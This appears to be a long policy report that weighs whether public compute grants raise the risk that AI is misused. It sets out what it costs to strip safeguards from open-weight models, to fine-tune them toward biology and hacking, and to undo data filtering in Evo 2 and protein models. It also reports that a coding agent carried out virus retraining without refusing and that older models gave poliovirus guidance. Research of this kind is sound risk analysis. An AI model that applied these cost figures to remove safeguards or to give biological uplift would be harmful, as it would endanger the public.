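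With 1.2×10^25 FLOP, EUROPA could train a dense 500-billion-parameter model on only 4 trillion tokens, too few for a competitive model of that size. A mixture-of-experts model would suit the budget far better. With 30 billion active parameters, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 3.6×10^24 FLOP, leaving 70% of the prize for experiments and reinforcement learning. The whole prize is about twice the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

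Domyn is also building its own cluster, Colosseum, in southern Italy. According to The Next Web's *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, the cluster has close to 6,000 Blackwell chips, and the company has raised about $1.1 billion, 90% of it as debt. Colosseum would yield about 1.6×10^26 FLOP if it ran for a year at 40% utilization. One month of that would exceed the entire EuroHPC prize. Domyn needs to earn money from the cluster and may not be able to reserve it for training for long, but it designed Colosseum for models with over a trillion parameters, so it clearly planned to train something large.

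The subsidy may have affected what Domyn publishes more than what it can train. Domyn sells models to banks, so it has an obvious reason to keep its best one private, but the contest required it to give this one away.

Progress so far has been modest. On October 20 Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that it had trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*). Training took about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. The main model should have around 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027. Sharka says that Europe needs more investment and that its companies need persuading to use European systems.

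The EU's 2024 contest for startups did more to bring in new developers. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists Tilde, a Latvian translation and chatbot company, among the four winners. Tilde used the GPU-hours it won to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages and published the weights. Tilde probably couldn't have paid for the training itself, but the model is far too weak to interest attackers, who can download stronger ones.

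### Would an attacker choose any of these models?

None of the published models seems to be more capable overall than models attackers could already download. Sarvam's smaller model can run on a laptop, which could make it attractive to them, but it scored 12 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, which is about the same size, scored 22.

Sarvam trained its models to refuse harmful requests, using examples of attempts to trick them. Even if it had done this badly, the effect on risk would have been small, because people can already download stronger models with the safeguards disabled.

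Language is the most likely exception. Sarvam tested its models in 22 Indian languages, with another AI model as the judge, and the larger one won 90% of its comparisons. A criminal who wants to write convincing scam messages in Odia or Santali might therefore prefer that model to one that is better at everything else. Such scams could do real harm, but far less than a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

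EUROPA has a better chance of competing with existing open models. By the catch-up formula, a team with its prize could match GPT-5 between July 2026 and March 2027. But Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, had nearly matched GPT-5 by January 2026. To add much risk, EUROPA would have to get far more from its compute than the formula predicts. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, has done this, but no European public project has come close.

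### Know-how outlasts the model

These comparisons may understate the programs' effect, because a model goes out of date within months but the people who trained it keep their skills. In Domyn's (2026) announcement of the award, Sharka calls the model important but the expertise and infrastructure behind it more important. An industry official told Nam that the Korean project had expanded the talent pool. Motif's engineers still know how to train a large model even though the ministry has stopped supplying them with chips.

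Sarvam shows how skills learned on subsidized compute can help a developer build later models with private money. The company says that it has proved its training and data pipelines and will use them for much larger models. Its next frontier model is for agents, coding and cybersecurity, according to Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026), and private investors are paying for much of it. If that model turns out to be dangerous, it would be fair to attribute part of the risk to the public chips on which Sarvam learned to train models.

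The subsidy is only partly responsible, since developers also get know-how from other sources. NVIDIA says its engineers helped Sarvam build its models, and Sarvam plans to open an office in San Francisco to recruit experienced researchers. Chinese developers also publish detailed accounts of their methods. Very few of the engineers who learn to run a 1,000-chip cluster will want to hurt anyone. The more realistic danger is that a few more companies become able to publish a near-frontier model, which would matter most if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

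Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is offering €125 million in a contest to found new frontier AI laboratories because it believes European researchers lack institutional support as well as money (The Next Web, *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*).

South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, into a separate and much bigger frontier program from March 2027, partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. At the price the ministry gave for its current chips, a tenth of that money would buy 1.6×10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. With that much compute, a team as skilled as Motif's could plausibly train a better model than any available to download. The model's effect on misuse would depend on whether the government wanted the weights published.

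## How little compute does it take to make an open-weight model dangerous?

A person who downloads an open-weight model can make it more dangerous by removing its safeguards, which exposes capabilities it already has, or by training it further on a hazardous subject to add new ones. Removing safeguards takes so little compute that almost any public allocation would cover it. Adding a hazardous capability to a small biological model can take nearly as little compute, but OpenAI got only modest gains when it tried this on a large language model with a far bigger assumed budget.

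### Removing safeguards

In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Models have since become much larger and more capable, but removing their safeguards still costs hundreds of dollars. In April 2026 independent safety evaluators removed the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, for under $500 in about ten hours. At $2 per H100-hour, $500 pays for at most 250 hours, or 3.5×10^20 FLOP. Moonshot used more than 16,000 times as much compute to train the model.

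Small models take even less compute to make dangerous. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports using between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours for each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with the 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours that other developers spent teaching raw pretrained models to follow instructions. An attacker therefore has little reason to start from a raw model that never had safeguards.

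The longest of those small runs used about 2.6×10^18 FLOP, which is less than the 4.5×10^18 that each student in the NAIRR class received. Memory can be a tighter limit than the number of operations. Even at half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 500 gigabytes, so just loading it takes at least seven of the eight 80-gigabyte H100s that a single server usually has.

Removing safeguards seems to expose more danger in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests that each model answered by its score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Removing the safeguards raised this product more in larger models, because they scored higher on WMDP. The measure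 is rough, since a model can pick the right answer from four and still give poor instructions. But it suggests that spending the same few hundred dollars on removing safeguards will expose more dangerous capability each time someone publishes a better model.

Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and often report that these withstand training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report in a survey that when outsiders test these safeguards, even the best fail within several hundred steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters). They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recommends such testing before every open release.

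Dombrowski and colleagues point out that users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and might then publish the result. For example, someone with a public grant could adapt a model to Latvian legal documents and unknowingly release a version that refuses less than the original. A competent attacker would gain almost nothing from this, since they could remove the refusals themselves in a few hours.

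### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who couldn't build such a model but could do a lot of extra training on it. This attacker has machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a GPU budget of at least $1 million. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of what OpenAI used to train the original model. The researchers also had OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which very few outsiders could match.

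They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and another for hacking.

The biology version improved substantially on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the biology version beat OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

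OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model that it had judged unable to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The lead over R1 probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage, because nobody had given R1 the same hostile training.

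The hacking version barely improved. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, it never succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general problems such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early.

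A better base model helps much more with those problems. NIST tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. OpenAI used different simulations, so its scores aren't directly comparable with NIST's. Still, an attacker who waited about a year for a better free model probably gained more hacking ability than one who spent $1 million on gpt-oss.

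Wallace and colleagues admit they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Reinforcement learning has also improved since 2025. The results are good evidence that a large budget didn't easily make that model much more dangerous, but they don't set an upper limit on what the same budget could do with a 2026 model.

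### Retraining Evo 2 in a weekend

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals and plants), so that the model would be bad at working with human viruses. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an attempt to undo this. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to retrain Evo 2 on viruses that infect people.

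It took her one weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760. The agent assembled the data from public sources, adapted existing training software and monitored the run. She sometimes had to step in, partly because of her own mistakes and partly because the agent was unreliable. The agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

The researchers measured the result in perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model chooses between when it predicts the next letter of DNA. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of about 4. The original Evo 2 had a median of 3.61 on the viruses in the new training set, hardly better than guessing, and retraining lowered this to 2.44. On similar viruses that Lukosiute had kept out of the training set, perplexity fell from 3.60 to 3.09. The second drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), so the model may mostly have memorized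 its training examples.

The experiment did not produce a dangerous tool. Predicting a viral genome falls far short of designing a more harmful virus, and Righetti and colleagues say that other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse. The experiment also doesn't show that a complete novice could do the same, since Lukosiute knew how to train AI models.

This result is better evidence about skill than about compute. Black, an expert in the field, had taken several weeks to do the original version of this work. Part of the difference is due to useful training code that another team had since published, and without a control group it is hard to tell how much of the rest is due to the agent. But compute had never been much of a barrier. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers retrained the 7-billion-parameter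 Evo 2 for 0.72 H100-hours on relatives of a held-back virus species. The model's perplexity on that species fell to its level on harmless DNA of the kind it was originally trained on.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Evo 2's developers relied on data filtering, removing hazardous material before pretraining so that the model would never learn it. Filtering is harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of just getting it to answer.

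In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some after removing documents that looked relevant to biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else.

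The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The filtering also withstood fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly broke the other safeguards in the comparison.

In steps, that is far more resistance than other defenses had shown. In compute it is still very little:

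6 × (6.9×10^9) × (3.05×10^8) ≈ 1.3×10^19 FLOP

The attack took about 9 H100-hours, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an attack costs about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. The original experiment doesn't quite support the $100 figure, because the attack ended before the model had fully recovered, but nothing in it suggests that full recovery would be expensive.

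O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models, when given a passage containing the answer, could use it about as well as the unfiltered model could. A model with a search tool may therefore not need to know the dangerous facts itself. A second type of defense helped against supplied passages, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

More precise filters may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

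Mildly filtering a model's training data may not reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and also halved its use of several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut back in this way.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, made the most careful measurement of how much compute it takes to undo data filtering. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences, with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took between 1.4 and 2.4×10^19 FLOP, or 12 to 20 H100-hours, which would cost $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour they assumed. The researchers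 used Isambard-AI, so a British public supercomputer has already supported work on removing a biological safeguard. Their aim was to test the safeguard, and they withheld the models and the fine-tuning code.

The compute needed to undo the filter rises quickly with model size. Going from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, multiplied it by 32 to 83. If that trend continued to 100 billion parameters, undoing the filter would take 0.8 to 4×10^21 FLOP, or roughly 600 to 3,000 H100-hours. This might deter a hobbyist, but a 5,000-hour EuroHPC starter grant would cover it. The extrapolation is crude, and the evidence conflicts on whether filters hold up better in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models took more retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover what had been filtered out, while Rathi and Radford found that they took less.

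### The ladder of compute scales

The table compares these results with a grant of 50,000 H100-hours, or 7×10^22 FLOP. That is the size of the NAIRR request described earlier and the most that a company can get from EuroHPC without experts scoring its plans. Where researchers reported only a price, the table converts it to hours at $2 per GPU-hour, which gives an upper limit, except in the row on OpenAI's attacker.

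| Scale in FLOP | What it has allowed | H100-hours | Share of a 50,000-hour grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | Removing refusals from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters; getting Evo 2 to predict a withheld virus species | 0.7–1.8 | Under 0.005% |
| 10^19 | Undoing the virus filter in a 3-billion-parameter protein model | 12–20 | 0.02–0.04% |
| 10^20 | Removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards; the Evo 2 weekend | Up to 250 and 380 | Up to 0.8% |
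| 10^21 to 10^22 | Training a 3-billion-parameter protein model from scratch, with viruses included | About 4,000 | 8% |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | OpenAI's assumed attacker, at $1 million: biology about level with o3 on outside tests, no clear gain in hacking | 500,000 | 10 grants |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Training Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 | 4 million | 80 grants |
| 10^26 | Training a frontier model, the best of which reach step 28.5 of 32 in NIST's simulated attack | 69 million | 1,400 grants |

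The last row is approximate because developers rarely publish their training compute. The row on OpenAI's attacker shows the budget the researchers assumed, since they didn't report how much compute they used.

In these examples, using more compute doesn't always produce a more dangerous model. Removing the safeguards of Kimi K2.5 takes less than 1% of the grant and gives the user an unrestricted version of a model that was near the frontier in January 2026. Training a small language model from scratch could use the whole grant and produce something harmless. A small amount of compute can produce a capable model only because somebody else has already used far more to train it and published the weights.

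### Where data and skill take over

Compute is not a serious obstacle to anything in the table that takes less than about 10^21 FLOP. That is about 700 H100-hours, which would cost around $1,400 at $2 per hour. Someone who can't make a model dangerous with that much compute is usually missing something other than compute. They may not need to remove refusals themselves, because other people publish models with the safeguards already disabled.

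Biological models are often limited by a lack of data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. A free supercomputer won't provide a harmful capability that depends on measurements nobody has made or published.

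Nobody knows how often this is the case. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but say they are unsure, partly because coding agents could gather results now scattered across the appendices of papers. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well, which suggests that restricting new datasets could work. But the quick Evo 2 result suggests that restricting data on one species would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public. Much of the text about known threats is already public, and Casper and colleagues doubt that getting training data is a meaningful barrier.

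The skill needed to run a training job is also becoming less of an obstacle. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. But laboratory skill is different, since the altered gpt-oss still couldn't match experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

Compute starts to matter again somewhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where an attacker could train a specialized model from scratch or run extended reinforcement learning on a large one. This is the range in which a public grant could most plausibly change what somebody can do with an existing model. The largest grant in Britain's open call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is nearly three times what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could buy for $1 million. To misuse it, the recipient would also need specialist data, a working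 reinforcement-learning system and a cover story that got past the reviewers. On the evidence from gpt-oss, the resulting model would have been about as good at biology as one that OpenAI already considered safe to sell.

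## What could the same users get without a public scheme?

Someone who can't get a public grant can rent chips, pay for an open-weight model that a company hosts, run a smaller model at home, or use a commercial chatbot. In late 2026 all of these are cheap for small jobs. Only rented chips can replace a large public grant, and renting that many costs millions of dollars.

### Renting chips

On November 28, 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Newer Nvidia chips cost far more, at $6.88 an hour for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Part of the premium is probably for memory. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a large model fits on fewer chips. At 40% utilization, 10^18 FLOP costs about $2 on an H100 and $3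 on a B200, so the H100 is the better buy for most training.

H100 rental prices vary a lot between sellers. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the price in actual deals well below the median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated the same month, gives a range from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Rates below $2 are often for capacity that the seller can interrupt (Narahari, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, 2026). Such capacity may suit someone who needs 20 hours, but not someone who needs 1,000 connected chips for six weeks.

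Sometimes no chips are available to rent at any advertised price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. A researcher rejected by a public scheme at that time might have had the money to rent GPUs elsewhere but found none available.

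### Using a model that already exists

Most people who want to do something with AI, harmful or not, don't need to train anything. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, lists hosted access to it at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Someone who uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens in a month pays $60. Smaller models are much cheaper. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b starting at $0.135 per million input tokens from one host, and for less from others.

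Hosted models usually keep their safeguards, and the host can see what a customer asks. Anyone who wants to run an altered copy of Kimi K3 needs a machine of their own, and a big one. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD (2026) ran the model on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. Eight B300s also have enough memory, and renting them for a month costs:

8 × $10.85 × 730 hours ≈ $63,000

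Three servers with eight H100s each could hold the weights for about $52,000 a month. The model would run more slowly on them, because H100s can't calculate directly in its 4-bit number format.

But someone with one harmful project may not need a month. Five hours on the eight B300s would cost about $430. Thunder Compute also says the older Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 run on a single H100 server, which costs about $24 an hour at the November price.

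These sums are already enough to develop dangerous cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 used public fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Users hadn't received the fixes yet, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

The same attack should get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If the price of hacking fell at the same rate, the $1,000 attack would cost $100 to $200 by late 2027. But chip prices have risen since the study, so the decline may have slowed.

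### Models at home and commercial chatbots

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the performance of frontier models within 6 to 12 months, according to the copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

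Epoch AI's 2026 comparisons put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, but they cover models of any size, so they don't show that home users have kept up equally well. Kimi K3's weights, for example, would fill the memory of about 49 RTX 5090s. Hobbyists do run heavily compressed copies of Kimi K2.6 on home machines that cost roughly $3,500 to $5,000, but only at around 7 to 10 tokens a second.

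A model run at home is less capable than the best hosted one, but nobody else can watch or stop its user. Commercial chatbots give the public some of the most capable models for free or for a modest subscription, but the company filters requests and can ban users. Public compute makes no difference to either option, except for someone who can't afford the graphics card needed to run a model at home.

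### What each kind of user can afford

The table uses the November 28 prices. It assumes that a student can spend up to about $1,000, an organized criminal group a few hundred thousand dollars, and a startup a few million. Real budgets vary widely, especially among criminals.

| What the user buys | Cost | Student | Criminal group | Startup | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of hosted Kimi K3 (10 million tokens in, 2 million out) | $60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
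| A small fine-tune (70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens) | $90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five hours of Kimi K3 on rented chips | $430 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An RTX 5090 | Up to $2,500 | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A month of Kimi K3 on rented chips | $63,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 H100-hours | $150,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A million H100-hours | $3 million | No | A few | Many | Yes |
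| A training run of 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | No | Almost none | A few | Yes |

Stripping the refusals from a small model takes less compute than the small fine-tune. The last row covers only the chip time for a single run, not staff, data or experiments. The same run would cost about $30 million on B200s, which is still a small sum for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough for almost 500 such runs at the table's price. A state could pay for everything in the table, though US export rules may stop some states from renting the chips.

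### Who checks a cloud customer?

Someone renting a few chips typically needs an email address and a way to pay. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly rental with no contract and setup in about 90 seconds.

US cloud companies have no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The commentary says they probably collect some information anyway, particularly from customers who rent a lot of compute. These informal checks can miss even large institutions, or at least fail to alert the government. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and its use became public only when Reuters journalists read Chinese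 procurement documents.

The United States came close to requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump ordered such a rule in January 2021, and the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed one three years later. The companies' foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

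Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* reports that Commerce thought the burden would be small because many cloud companies already collected the necessary information. But companies complained about the cost and warned that honest AI developers would move to clouds outside the US, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

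Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the proposal seems to have stalled since. Of two entries in trackers of AI laws, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists it as under review, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* describes it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which was the source of the reporting requirement.

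A narrower requirement took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centers outside the US to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them, to find companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

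This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format. An H100 has about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running nonstop, they would provide 6.6 million GPU-hours a year.

Chip sellers have added checks of their own. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers have told smaller cloud companies they won't supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) says that Nvidia also wants to know who these companies' customers are and how much capacity each needs.

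These measures make it harder for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster, but they do very little to stop a criminal in Ohio or Frankfurt from renting eight chips for an evening. The new rule limits remote access based on where a customer has its headquarters and how much compute it gets, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use.

### Applying for public compute

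Public schemes require much more. A NAIRR applicant needs an eligible American organization, a named investigator and a written research proposal, and may wait weeks or months for a decision. Britain's largest open call adds peer review and a partial lottery. Successful applicants log in with personal accounts, and the job scheduler records which chips each account used and for how long.

Some public schemes are fast. EuroHPC promises its 5,000-hour Playground grants within two working days, which is fast enough to compete with a cloud company, but the recipient still has to identify a company and describe a project.

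A person with harmful plans would rarely accept these conditions to save a little money. Each student in the NAIRR class gets 20 hours on half an A100, which would cost about $30 even at the H100 price. A Playground grant is worth up to $15,000, a large sum for a lone attacker, but a job that could fit within a few hundred GPU-hours doesn't need most of it.

The greater risk is from people who already have an account. A graduate student who has spent months getting an allocation for honest work can misuse a few hours of it at no extra cost. Staff could identify the student from the logs afterwards, but they wouldn't prevent the misuse unless someone was monitoring the jobs. Even in this case, the scheme saves the student only the price of renting similar compute for a few hours.

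### Large grants are hard to replace

The argument that users could get the compute elsewhere is weakest for the largest grants, which can also produce the most capable models. Britain's largest open-call grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cost about $4 million to rent. OpenEuroLLM's grant would cost nearly $20 million, and the 18 million GPU-hours that India promised Sarvam would cost $53 million. Very few professors or young companies could raise these amounts for chips alone.

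The rental price may understate the value of what these recipients get. In a shortage like that of early 2026, a university with $20 million to spend might still wait months for a cloud company to free up enough connected chips. But buyers of this size can usually negotiate a discount, and some startups could raise the money from investors, as Sarvam later did.

I think this objection is right about the recipients. A defender of public compute can't dismiss a multimillion-hour grant by pointing out that anyone can rent an H100 for $3 an hour. But the recipients are few, the funder knows who they are, and someone is unlikely to build a cyberweapon in secret at a national laboratory. Harm is still more likely to come from a published model. Without that model, a stranger who would misuse it could download Kimi K3, or whichever open-weight model is strongest by then, for free instead of paying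 for a $20 million training run.

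## Which criminals, terrorists and lone attackers are short of compute?

A person is compute-constrained if more compute alone would enable them to do something harmful. Few would-be attackers fit that description. Cybercriminals come closest, because they can turn compute directly into more attacks, but they have little reason to apply for a public grant. A public scheme could matter more to a researcher who already has an account and can use free chips without further approval.

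The table ranks five kinds of actor, starting with the one most limited by compute.

| Actor | Main obstacle now | Would more compute alone help? | Could they use a public scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal | Access to the best models, and the cost of each attempt | Yes, it pays for more attempts | Rarely |
| Researcher with an allocation | Almost always, no wish to do harm | Sometimes, for jobs beyond a personal budget | They already do |
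| Trained scientist acting alone | Usually no wish to do harm, then missing data and laboratory work | A little, for biological design tools | Only with an account |
| Terrorist group | Skill, organization and secrecy | Very little | Almost never |
| Novice | Skill | Hardly at all | Perhaps through a class |

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants' five tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together make up the core of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use the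 best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

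So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The margin of error on the main result allows for a completion rate of up to 17% with AI, a rise of more than 10 percentage points.

A rise of that size could greatly increase the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would go from 0.15% to about 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. However, the tasks in the trial were simpler than making influenza, and the laboratory supplied all the equipment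 and materials.

Lack of compute didn't hold the participants back. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $21 even if every token were billed at Kimi K3's output price. Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Late-2026 models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a novice can get those models with an ordinary subscription.

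### The dispute over hands-on skill

The trial's result would not surprise Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), she argues that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice or by working beside someone who has them.

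Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it, then sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work with them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. After growing the germ, a group must also produce enough of it, keep it stable and find a way to spread it.

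Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, think people overrate this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that language models can describe in words what such a success requires. They report that three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance when asked about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

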